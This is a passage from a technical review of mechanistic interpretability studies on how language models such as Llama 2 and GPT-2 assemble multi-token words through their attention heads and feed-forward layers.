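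The model could still recover multi-token words faster than artificially split ones, since only the multi-token words have fragments that appeared together in the training data. Measuring this difference would require reading both kinds of word by the same method, for instance by using Patchscopes on the artificial splits as well. If Patchscopes also read those best at layers 5 to 7, the apparent speed advantage of multi-token words would disappear.

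### Why do the rates fall in later layers?

All the curves fall after their peak. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the hidden state gradually changes from representing the current word to representing the model's prediction of the next one.

The three tests start failing at different depths. Patchscopes declines after layer 7, the lens after layers 15 to 17, and the classifier only after layer 20. The lens is at its best at layer 15, where Patchscopes is already well past its peak. If the word were simply disappearing, we would expect the tests to start failing at about the same depth, so at least some of the decline comes from a mismatch between the state and the test.

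Patchscopes feeds the hidden state to the first layers, which may be unable to process a vector from a much later layer. The lens compares every state with the input embeddings, but the state becomes less similar to them as it comes to represent the model's prediction of the next token.

Busigin and Pinter's results at layer 30 also count against the idea that the recovered word breaks up again. In the best fifth of their artificial splits, canonicity averaged 0.97. The lens's success rate has been falling for more than ten layers by then, but the split and intact versions of the word are still almost identical, so the late layers affect a well-reconstructed split and the intact word alike. Applying the lens to intact words at every layer would show how much of the decline is unrelated to splitting.

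### The words that never come out

Patchscopes never recovers 22.6% of multi-token words, which Kaplan and colleagues take as a hint that these words might be missing from the inner lexicon. But a word could be present in a form that a single vector doesn't capture, or the test could fail on a word the vector does contain. There is some evidence for each explanation.

Several results suggest that the model hasn't learned some of these words well enough. The real words that the classifier rejected as nonwords were often rare and complex. In a later experiment, Kaplan and colleagues looked for words to add to the vocabulary by running Patchscopes on three kinds of text. Patchscopes recovered 72.9% of multi-token words from WikiText-103, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts in PubMed, and only 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. The drop from general to specialist English fits the idea that recovery depends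 on how well the model has learned a word.

The Arabic figure is harder to interpret. The Arabic words had to occur at least 50 times in the test text, while words from WikiText-103 needed only one occurrence, so the Arabic words were common in Arabic. They may still have been rare in Llama 2's training data. Tokenizers also tend to split Arabic words into more fragments than English ones, and the model passes only if it reproduces every fragment in the right order.

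Morand and colleagues separated the effects of rarity and length, though only for names in English news articles. They tested Pythia and Phi models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they kept the model fixed and trained one vector that prompts it to write out a name. The model received this vector and the hidden state from the name's last token, without the original text. The best models wrote exactly the right name in up to 65% of cases. When the researchers sorted the names by number of tokens and by how often they occur in the Pile, they found that frequency was the main factor and length mattered less.

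They also tested whether a hidden state simply preserves whatever tokens came before it, by training new prompts on random three-token sequences that came from the same articles and ended at a word boundary. The best model, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of these, so the 65% must depend on something specific to names. Like Kaplan and colleagues' results, this supports the idea of an inner lexicon that covers frequent items better than rare ones.

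However, Morand and colleagues found that a model can still recover a name that is missing from the last hidden state. When they gave Phi-2 the original text together with the hidden state, exact matches rose from 64% to 93%. The model can copy the name from the text, so the hidden state only has to identify which name to copy. Even this isn't trivial, because with random three-token sequences the model managed at most 19%.

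The difference between 64% and 93% matters for interpreting the 22.6%. In ordinary use, the model can still attend to the earlier fragments when it needs the exact spelling. Feucht and colleagues describe earlier studies that found facts about a name, such as the location of the Space Needle, concentrated at its last token, but the last token can hold those facts without containing every fragment of the name. Patchscopes removes the original text, so a word counts as a failure if part of it exists only at the earlier positions.

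Morand and colleagues found signs that the information about a name is spread across its tokens in this way. They could decode more names from the average of all the tokens' hidden states than from the last token's state alone. The gain was largest at the input, before any layer had run, where they could decode 51% of names from the average and 33% from the last token. An average doesn't preserve the order of the tokens, and in one case the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". But at the middle layers they could decode up to 64% from the last token alone, more than from the average at the input, so the model does more than collect the fragments in one place.

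A correct readout also doesn't prove that the vector held the whole name, because the model can sometimes guess the name from its last token. At the input, the vector contains only that token, yet the model still got 33% of the names right. About 13% of the names in the test had only one token, so even if the model got all of those right, roughly 20 of the 33 percentage points must come from longer names that it guessed. A trained prompt makes such guesses easier because it can steer the model towards the kind of name that appears in news articles. Kaplan and colleagues used no training, and their test did not work well in the first layers, so guessing probably accounts for less of their 77.4%, though it could still account for some.

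Other failures come from the test itself. Morand and colleagues report that the wrong answers were often close in meaning to the right ones. Their scoring would reject "New York City" as an answer for "NYC", although the hidden state clearly represents the right place. A test that requires every fragment in order will miss a state that contains a word's meaning but not its exact spelling. *Defragmenting Language Models* gives another example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which is the exception to the trend with size. That model tends to begin its output with reasoning text, which the paper suggests may stop it from simply repeating the word. If so, the low score results from how the model begins its output and is weak evidence about its hidden states.

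Failures also occur with words the model knows. All the artificially split words have their own token, but the lens never found 6.8% of them at any layer. Busigin and Pinter show that the same word can succeed or fail depending on where it is split. Splitting "gender" into "g" and "ender" gave a canonicity of 0.98 and hardly changed the model's predictions, but splitting it into "ge" and "nder" gave a canonicity of 0.36, and almost none of the likely continuations matched. Like "advanced", this is an extreme case, but it shows that a model can fail to assemble a word it knows. The tokenizer determines where a multi-token word is split, so some of the 22.6% may have failed because of their split.

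The 22.6% could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of words missing from the inner lexicon, because some of these words may be present in another form and some of the 77.4% may be good guesses. Of the three causes, familiarity has the strongest evidence, since rare items do worse in both Kaplan and colleagues' and Morand and colleagues' experiments, but no experiment has yet measured how many failures each cause explains. An easy control would be to run Patchscopes on intact single-token words. The model has a complete representation of these from the start, so their failure rate would estimate how often the test itself goes wrong.

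### Predicting a failure from an early layer

For artificial splits, it is possible to predict after only a few layers whether the model will reconstruct the word. Busigin and Pinter ranked two-fragment splits by canonicity. They labelled the top fifth successful and the bottom fifth failed, and left out the 60% in between. They then averaged the early hidden states of each group and took the direction from one average to the other:

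$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state of a group at the last fragment. To score a new split with hidden state $h$, they computed $\hat{d} \cdot h$. A high score means the state lies towards the successful side. In Llama 2-7B they did this at layer 2, the third of the 32 layers. They chose this layer because it was where their copying experiment had closed 80% of the gap, not because it gave the best predictions.

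They report the results as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful split gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{d} \cdot h_{\text{successful}} > \hat{d} \cdot h_{\text{failed}})$$

Suppose three successful splits score 5, 4 and 2, and three failed ones score 3, 1 and 0. There are nine ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and the AUROC would be 1 if every success scored higher than every failure.

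The AUROC was 0.94 when each split word appeared alone and 0.97 when the words appeared in sentences from WikiText-103. These figures describe slightly different tasks, because the researchers fitted a new direction and measured canonicity again for the sentences. Both times, they tested the direction on words they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to about chance (0.49 to 0.52), so the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself.

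A direction fitted on isolated words had an AUROC of 0.91 when applied to sentences containing other words, so it isn't specific to words without context. This transfer works only in the early layers. In later layers, the last fragment's hidden state takes in information from the rest of the sentence, and the direction from isolated words becomes less accurate. A direction fitted on sentences remains accurate there, so the later states still contain the information, but in a different form.

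The pattern held in all twelve models tested, which had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. At the layer chosen for each model, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. Pythia-1B was the weakest on isolated words.

These figures would be lower on ordinary data, because leaving out the middle 60% removes the hardest cases. Splits just above and just below the median have almost the same canonicity, and no predictor could reliably rank them. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores and canonicity are jointly normal. An AUROC of 0.94 between the outer fifths then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. With the same correlation, the AUROC for separating the upper half of all splits from the lower half would be about 0.80. This would still be a useful predictor, but flagging failures while a model is running would require handling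 the middle cases too.

It is also unclear what the direction detects. Many of the worst splits that Busigin and Pinter list end in a single letter, such as media|n and corpo|r. The early hidden state still contains a lot of information about the last fragment, so the direction could partly detect short endings. Testing on new words doesn't rule this out, because the same ending can occur in both sets. Some evidence suggests that the direction detects more than short endings. The AUROC rises over the first layers, although the identity of the last fragment is available from the start, and splits such as ge|nder fail without a short ending. Repeating the test within groups of splits that share a last fragment would show whether the direction detects more than the ending.

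Busigin and Pinter tested the predictor only on artificial splits. But once they have the direction, they need only a word's hidden state to score it, so the predictor could also score the multi-token words that Patchscopes never recovers. If these words scored much lower than the others, the model probably failed to assemble them in its first layers. If they scored equally high, it is more likely that Patchscopes failed to read them out.

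## How does information from the earlier fragments reach the last one?

Only attention moves information between positions, so everything the last fragment's hidden state contains about the earlier fragments came through attention. In Llama 2-7B, most of this transfer happens in the second and third of the 32 layers, and much of it goes through three attention heads. In some other models, mostly older ones, the transfer happens over many more layers, and nobody has yet shown why. The studies below number layers and heads from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

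### Which tokens does the last fragment attend to?

Kaplan and colleagues searched 1,000 Wikipedia articles and found 5,571 words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two fragments. For each layer, they measured the average attention weight from the second fragment to the first. For comparison, they measured the weight from single-token words to the token before them, which usually belongs to another word.

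The second fragment's attention to the first is high in the first two or three layers, then falls by up to about 90%. Single-token words show a similar but much lower early peak in attention to the token before them. The second fragment attends to the preceding token more than a single-token word does in layers 1 and 2, and less in layers 3 to 17. From layer 18 on, which of the two attends more keeps changing. Words of three and four fragments showed a similar pattern. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the fragments and then largely ignores them.

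The comparison isn't quite fair, because the token before a whole word is often "the", "of" or a comma. A model may attend less to such tokens simply because they contain little information. An attention weight also doesn't measure how much information a head copies from a token. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on a token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the vector it copies is close to zero.

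Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid the second problem by looking at the vectors that each head adds. Suppose the vector $y$ at some position is the sum of several contributions $z_1, z_2$ and so on. They define

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of a contribution is its share of the total proximity. If $y$ = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the proximities are 4 and 2, so the first contribution has an importance of two thirds.

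They applied this measure to Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text and found two relevant kinds of head. Previous-token heads take more than half of their influence from the token just before in at least 70% of cases, whatever that token is. Subword merging heads bring information from earlier fragments of the same word but don't meet that definition. The merging heads are in the lower layers, where they are among the most important heads, but they matter only at the second and later fragments of a word.

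The tokenizer really does split these words, and they appear in ordinary text, so the result supports the account by Kaplan and colleagues with a better measure. But neither the size of a contribution nor its closeness to the total shows how much it affects the model's output, if at all.

### What do the weights of GPT-2 show?

Kamoda and colleagues studied the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, without running the model. They could do this because the layer's input at position $i$ is just the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position embedding $p_i$, a vector that GPT-2 learned for each place in the text. The model then divides the sum by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

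Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, the score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's weights. Multiplying out $(e_i + p_i)W(e_j + p_j)^\top$ and $b(e_j + p_j)^\top$ gives the six terms. Each term depends on different information, so one can study the effect of the tokens separately from that of their positions.

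The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ measures the affinity between two tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Kamoda and colleagues took "iens" as the current token and calculated its affinity with all 50,257 vocabulary entries. "sap" had the highest affinity in heads 4 and 7. In head 7, the second highest was "Al", which combines with "iens" to form "Aliens". Similarly, "tarian" had the highest affinity with "Liber" in head 4, and "yo" had the highest affinity with "Tok" in head 7.

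These are individual examples, so the researchers also compared the affinities with how often each pair of tokens occurs together in a large collection of web text. They again used the AUROC, which here is roughly the probability that a token that comes before the current one in the text has a higher affinity than one that doesn't. Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 reached 0.88, head 11 reached 0.81 and head 6 reached 0.79. Several heads scored below 0.5. Head 1, for instance, has the highest affinity between a token and itself, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens".

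The AUROC counts all neighbouring tokens, including pairs such as "of the", so it doesn't show that head 7 specializes in words. The head's highest-ranked pairs also include "Michael Jackson" and "aluminum chloride". It seems to match tokens that often occur together, whether or not there is a space between them.

Two other terms depend only on position. In head 7, $b\,p_j^\top$ rises steadily with $j$. A token can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this term is always highest for the most recent tokens. The term $p_i W p_j^\top$ rises and falls in waves along the text, but it is also high near the current position. Together, the two terms concentrate attention on the last few tokens. On real text, head 7 attended to nearby tokens, as expected from the weights. Head 1 did not, because its affinity between identical tokens outweighs the effect of position.

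The last two terms that combine a token with a position have little effect, but $b\,e_j^\top$, which depends only on the earlier token, has a large effect. In head 7, this term is higher for rarer tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68), so the head is biased against very common tokens.

Head 7 therefore gives a high score to a token that is nearby, fits the current token and isn't too common. An earlier fragment of the same word usually meets all three conditions. Unlike experiments with artificial splits, this result concerns fragments that GPT-2 received in training. However, it covers only one layer of a small model from 2019, and it shows where a head attends but not what the head copies or whether later layers use that information.

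Kamoda and colleagues also point out that the model should have some way of switching this behaviour off for whole words, which don't need to collect anything from their neighbours. They did not find one in the weights. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in a newer model, Google's Gemma 7B, that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to a marker at the start of the text. Attending to the marker may be a way of copying nothing in particular. A head that worked like this for fragments would have the switch that Kamoda and colleagues were looking for.

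### Pairs of words that share a fragment

Busigin and Pinter built pairs of artificially split words to find out which components cause a word to form. The two words in each pair differ in only one fragment, but the model reconstructs one well and the other badly, as measured by canonicity, the late similarity between a split word and its intact form.

| Pair | Well reconstructed | Badly reconstructed | What differs at the last position |
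|---|---|---|---|
| Same last fragment | po\|or (0.91) | err\|or (0.48) | Only what attention brings from the first fragment |
| Same first fragment | fo\|lder (0.94) | fo\|od (0.51) | The last fragment's own embedding |

Po|or and err|or both end in the fragment "or", so the last position starts with the same embedding in each word, and any difference that appears there must come from attention. In fo|lder and fo|od, attention can draw on the same first fragment, so the difference should come mainly from how the model processes "lder" and "od".

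A head's attention weights depend on the current token as well as on the earlier one, so "lder" and "od" could attend to "fo" to different degrees. To test whether attention still delivers similar vectors to both words, Busigin and Pinter compared the output of layer 1's attention within each of the 6,254 pairs with the same first fragment. The average cosine similarity was 0.95, against 0.74 for words with different first fragments, so the two words in a pair do receive nearly the same vector.

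They then used activation patching, copying one component's output from po|or into err|or to see how far err|or moves towards "poor". Without any intervention, the average similarity to the well-reconstructed word was 0.44 in the 6,409 pairs with the same last fragment. Copying the output of layer 1's attention raised it to 0.69. The well-reconstructed word itself reaches 0.91, so the intervention closed 53% of the gap between 0.44 and 0.91.

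No other single component had such a large effect. Copying the attention output of layer 0 did nothing, although that layer could already have brought in the first fragment. Copying attention outputs from later layers also changed little. Copying the entire hidden state closed about 60% of the gap after layer 1 and more than 80% after layer 2. Kaplan and colleagues found unusually strong attention to the first fragment in the same two layers. One study used artificial splits and the other used words that the tokenizer really splits, so their agreement is some evidence that the model handles both similarly.

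For pairs that share a first fragment, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Most of the difference arises in the feed-forward layer.

The 53% figure for Llama 2-7B comes only from pairs whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30, so it describes strong contrasts between success and failure. An average pair of split words would have a smaller gap, and attention could account for a different share of it.

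### Is this specific to split words?

Layer 1 might bring in information from the previous token everywhere, not just between fragments of a word. Busigin and Pinter tested this with 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, paired so that both had the same second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". As before, they copied layer 1's attention output at "cat" from one run to the other. A two-word sequence has no single-token version, so they measured similarity to the late hidden state of the source run. On this measure, the intervention closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words.

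Layer 1 also moves information between separate words, but the effect is about eight times as large when the two tokens belong to one word. But in "the cat" and "a cat", the first word barely affects what "cat" refers to. A stricter comparison would use pairs such as "ice cream" and "face cream", where the first word changes what the second refers to. If the effect there were close to 50%, layer 1 would be combining tokens that belong together whether or not they form one word, as head 7 in GPT-2 appears to do for "Michael Jackson".

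### What do the attention heads copy?

Llama 2-7B has 32 heads in each layer. Busigin and Pinter copied their outputs one at a time and found that head 27 of layer 1 alone closes 17% of the gap. Heads 24 and 28 close 7% when copied together. Copying all three closes 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. Many other heads make small contributions that account for the rest of the 53%.

Replacing the attention weights in the err|or run with those from the po|or run changed almost nothing. Replacing the first fragment's value vector, the vector that the heads copy from it, produced nearly the whole effect. The last fragment attends to "err" much as it does to "po" but copies different information. Measurements of attention weights, such as those by Kaplan and colleagues, can therefore show when the model collects fragments but probably can't show whether it will form the word.

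The copied vector points only slightly towards the whole word. The mean cosine similarity between what the three heads write and the input embedding of the whole word is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so an average of 0.053 over thousands of words is unlikely to be an accident. But the whole-word direction accounts for less than 0.3% of the vector's squared length (0.053²).

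This small part is still somewhat related to how well the model reconstructs the whole word. Busigin and Pinter measured how far the three heads' combined output extends in the direction of the whole word and found that this measure had a rank correlation of 0.52 with reconstruction quality.

The limit on attention helps explain why the signal can't be much stronger. The value vector at "po" depends only on "po" and the text before it, so it is the same whether the word continues as "poor", "poet" or "police". A vector that strongly favored "poor" would be wrong for the other two. The heads can use the current fragment to adjust how much of each vector they copy, but they can't copy information about the combined fragments from the earlier position, because the later fragment isn't available there.

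Pairs with the same first fragment support this. Attention delivers almost the same vector for fo|lder, which works, and fo|od, which doesn't. In head 27, the cosine similarity within these pairs is 0.998. The vector mainly identifies the first fragment, and can't be a general signal that the fragments have formed a word. The model still has to combine the first fragment's identity with the last fragment.

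### What happens in longer words?

Information from the first fragment takes more layers to reach the last one when a word has more than two fragments. Busigin and Pinter extended their pairs to words of up to six fragments that differ only in the first fragment, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. Copying the hidden state at the last fragment closes 80% of the gap at layer 2 for two fragments, at layer 5 for three or four, and at layer 6 for six. Even in the longest words, most of the information has arrived within the first fifth of the network.

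The distance between the differing fragment and the last one matters, as well as the word's length. When the researchers varied only the middle fragment in 4,609 pairs of three-fragment words, the 80% mark came at layer 3 instead of layer 5. That is still one layer later than in two-fragment words, even though the differing fragment is next to the last one in both cases.

Attention lets the last fragment draw directly on the first, however far apart they are. Information can also travel in steps. In "anticipation", for example, one layer could move information from "ant" to the position of "ic", and a later layer could move the combined information from there to the end of the word.

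To test this, Busigin and Pinter took a word that the model reconstructs well and replaced the hidden states at its middle positions with those from the other word in the pair, which the model reconstructs badly. The middle fragments are identical in both words, so these states can differ only in the information they carry from the first fragment. If the last fragment didn't use that information, the replacement would have no effect.

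The second fragment position matters most at layer 2 and the third about one layer later, whether the word has three, four or five fragments. In five-fragment words, each middle position matters for two or three layers, and each starts to matter about one layer after the one before it. We would expect this pattern if the fragments relay information along the word.

Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and up to 21% in five-fragment words. In the longer words, this loss was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the losses from replacing each position alone, so when one position is replaced, the others can partly make up for it. The percentages understate the effect because even a badly reconstructed word has a canonicity well above zero. If the baselines for five-fragment words are about the same as for two-fragment words, roughly 0.95 for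 success and 0.43 for failure, then a 21% loss is nearly two fifths of the difference between them. The rest could come through direct attention to the first fragment or through relays at other layers, since the researchers replaced states at only one layer at a time.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that these parallel routes limit how many layers extra fragments add. This would explain why going from three fragments to six adds only one layer, but not why going from two to three adds three layers. If each fragment passed its information only to the next one, each extra fragment should add one layer.

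### Why do some models take longer?

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention first brings in information from the earlier fragment and the feed-forward layers then combine it, but the number of layers this takes varies widely. Of the properties they compared, only position encoding, which is how a model keeps track of the order of its tokens, matches this variation.

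GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT use learned absolute positions, adding a separate learned vector for each place in the text. Llama 2 uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that determine the attention scores by an angle that grows with position. As a result, position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to that distance.

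The table gives the first layer at which copying the last fragment's hidden state closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
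| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize these results as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. For two-fragment words, the rotary models need only layers 1 to 3. BLOOM falls between the two groups. It matches the fastest learned-position model on two-fragment words but is as slow as GPT-2 XL on four-fragment words.

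The researchers also measured how long attention keeps collecting information from the first fragment. They copied the hidden state at that position from the well-reconstructed word, one layer at a time. Copying should stop helping once attention has finished collecting the information. The first position stops being essential by layer 1 or 2 in the rotary models, but not until layers 5 to 8 in the models with learned positions.

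In GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the last fragment's state after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap, which seems to conflict with Kamoda and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's first layer already attends to matching fragments. But the information could have reached the last fragment by then and still have little effect in this test, because later layers continue to bring in the other word's first fragment, which may outweigh it. The two studies also used different sizes of GPT-2, and the smallest, which Kamoda and colleagues used, may move the information in earlier layers.

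### Is position encoding the cause?

Busigin and Pinter propose that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token precisely, and so collect the first fragment in one step. A model with learned absolute positions would first have to compute which positions are adjacent, which could take several layers. They say they have not tested this explanation.

Work on rotary encoding makes the first half plausible. Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B and showed mathematically how such a head can work. Rotary encoding divides each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Suppose all tokens have the same vector for a pair, and the head's weights rotate the current token's vector by one extra step, so that it lines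 up exactly with the previous token. At distance $d$, a pair with speed $g$ then contributes an amount proportional to

$$\cos\big(g\,(d-1)\big)$$

For the fastest pair, this value is 1 at the previous token, 0.54 at the tokens on either side of it and −0.42 at a distance of three. For the slowest, it is practically 1 at all these distances, so it doesn't help the head tell them apart. A head can bring the weight on the previous token arbitrarily close to 1 by using the fast pairs and making the vectors long enough. Barbero and colleagues also proved that a head without position encoding cannot do this.

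The second half of the explanation is less convincing. Kamoda and colleagues showed that GPT-2 favours nearby tokens from its first layer, so a model with learned positions doesn't need several layers to distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones. Such a model may still be unable to single out exactly the previous token. But in the paired experiments, the input contained only a start marker and the fragments, so there were very few positions to attend to, and even a head that tracks distance imprecisely should have put considerable weight on the first fragment.

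The pattern could also come from some other difference between the models. Those with learned positions date from 2019 to 2022 and the rotary ones from 2021 to 2024, and newer models also differ in their training. Models from the same family have so much in common that they hardly count as separate evidence. Excluding BLOOM, there are seven families, three of them with learned positions. Assigning the three learned-position labels to families at random would give them to the three slowest families one time in 35, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

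The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo. They were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J uses rotary position encoding, while GPT-Neo uses learned position embeddings. For two fragments, GPT-J needs until layer 1 and GPT-Neo needs until layer 5. GPT-J is more than four times as large, but size is unlikely to be the reason, since Pythia-410M is smaller than GPT-Neo and needs only until layer 3. Because GPT-J and GPT-Neo both came out in 2021, the difference between them also counts against the idea that newer models are faster merely because they are newer.

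A stronger test would be to remove the fast rotations from heads 24, 27 and 28 in layer 1 of Llama 2-7B. If the explanation is right, words should then form later or less reliably. Urrutia (2025) used a similar intervention in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, controlling how well a transformer did on simple artificial tasks by limiting which rotation speeds its heads could use.

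The most direct way to test whether position encoding determines how many layers a model needs to join a word's fragments would be to train models that differ only in that encoding. Barbero and colleagues trained two 2-billion-parameter models this way, one with rotary encoding and one with no position encoding, and found that the rotary model predicted text better. They did not examine how either model joins fragments. The paired experiment could be run on two such models and a third that uses learned positions.

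## Is the word looked up in the feed-forward layers or computed there?

Once attention has brought information about the earlier fragments to the last one, the feed-forward layers have to turn it into a representation of the whole word. In one account, the layers act as a memory in which the fragments together form a key, and they return the word stored under that key. In the other, they calculate the word's representation from the fragments by a general rule. The experiments show that feed-forward layers play a large part in building this representation, but not which account is right, and a model could well do some of both.

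### The key-value account

The memory account goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector $x$ at a position by one matrix, applies a simple function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without constant terms, this is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

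Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which is a row of the first matrix, and a value $v_i$, which is a row of the second. Its activation $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is large if $x$ matches the key and zero or close to zero if it doesn't. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

A neuron can respond to a combination of fragments if it also has a negative constant term. Suppose $x \cdot k_i$ is 1 if only the fragment "ing" or only a preceding "Trend" is present, and 2 if both are. With a constant of −1, the activation is 1 for "Trending" and 0 for either fragment alone. If $v_i$ represents the word "Trending", the neuron has looked the word up.

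Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, collected the 25 passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower nine layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of the patterns concerned a topic, such as television shows.

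The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that actually followed the passage that most activated the corresponding neuron. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and did so in up to 3.5% of cases in the layers above. The evidence about values is therefore weakest in the lower layers, where detokenization takes place. But a value that represents the word that just ended would also fail this test, because only a match with the next token counts. The model also had a vocabulary of about 270,000 entries, so it probably had few words to assemble from fragments.

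Even in this account, a layer rarely returns a single stored item. A typical input activated 10 to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons might store very common patterns, while most outputs combine many values.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues hand-built feed-forward layers that provably map a set of keys to chosen values (*Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, 2025). Such a layer can therefore work as a lookup table, but they note that it is still unclear how trained models store facts.

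### Neurons that respond to particular words

Elhage and colleagues found the neuron for "Trending" by browsing. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched systematically for such neurons in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each phrase, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words.

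On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German.

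One such neuron can't identify a phrase, but several together can. For "social security", the summed activations of three neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other token combinations in the data. As an invented example, suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 for "social security", 3 for a different unrelated phrase, and 0 for everything else. The sum is then 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for any other phrase.

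Researchers call this sharing of neurons "superposition", because the layer represents more things than it has neurons. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token combinations, so a layer can't have a neuron for each. Sharing causes little confusion here because only one combination can occur at a given position.

If models store words this way, a lookup doesn't need a separate neuron for each word. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that a group of neurons can also identify something because each detects a different meaningful part of it. Three neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would together identify a living female soccer player, even if the model stored no entry for that combination. Their method can't easily distinguish this from superposition. They also used phrases made of whole words, which models may process differently from word fragments.

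### The word in the output of the feed-forward layers

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment on words with typos, this time applying the input-embedding lens to what each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream rather than to the hidden state. The correctly spelled word appeared in the feed-forward outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state.

The lens found more words in the hidden state at its best layer than in the feed-forward output at any single layer. But it found 70% of the words in the feed-forward output of at least one layer, compared with 66% for the hidden states.

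The introduction to the same paper gives a higher figure, saying that a feed-forward layer writes the whole word at the last fragment for 85% of the evaluated words. It doesn't say which experiment this comes from. The section on feed-forward layers also reports 85%, but as the success rate of the lens on hidden states in a different experiment, before any intervention. The 70% is the safer figure because the paper describes how it was measured, though it applies only to words with typos.

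The feed-forward layers would produce this order whether they retrieve the word or compute it, because either way they add the result to the hidden state. The hidden state is a sum of many contributions, so one contribution can clearly match a word before that word outweighs everything else in the sum.

### Removing the outputs that carry the word

To test whether the model needs these outputs, Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split them before the ending, as in eat|ing. They used the lens to find the feed-forward layers whose output at the ending matched the whole word, usually one or two of the 32, and set those outputs to zero. The share of words the lens could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little or no effect.

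Part of this fall follows from how they chose the outputs. The lens score after layer $L$ for a word with embedding $e_v$ is a sum of contributions from the starting embedding ($x_0$), the attention layers ($a_\ell$) and the feed-forward layers ($m_\ell$):

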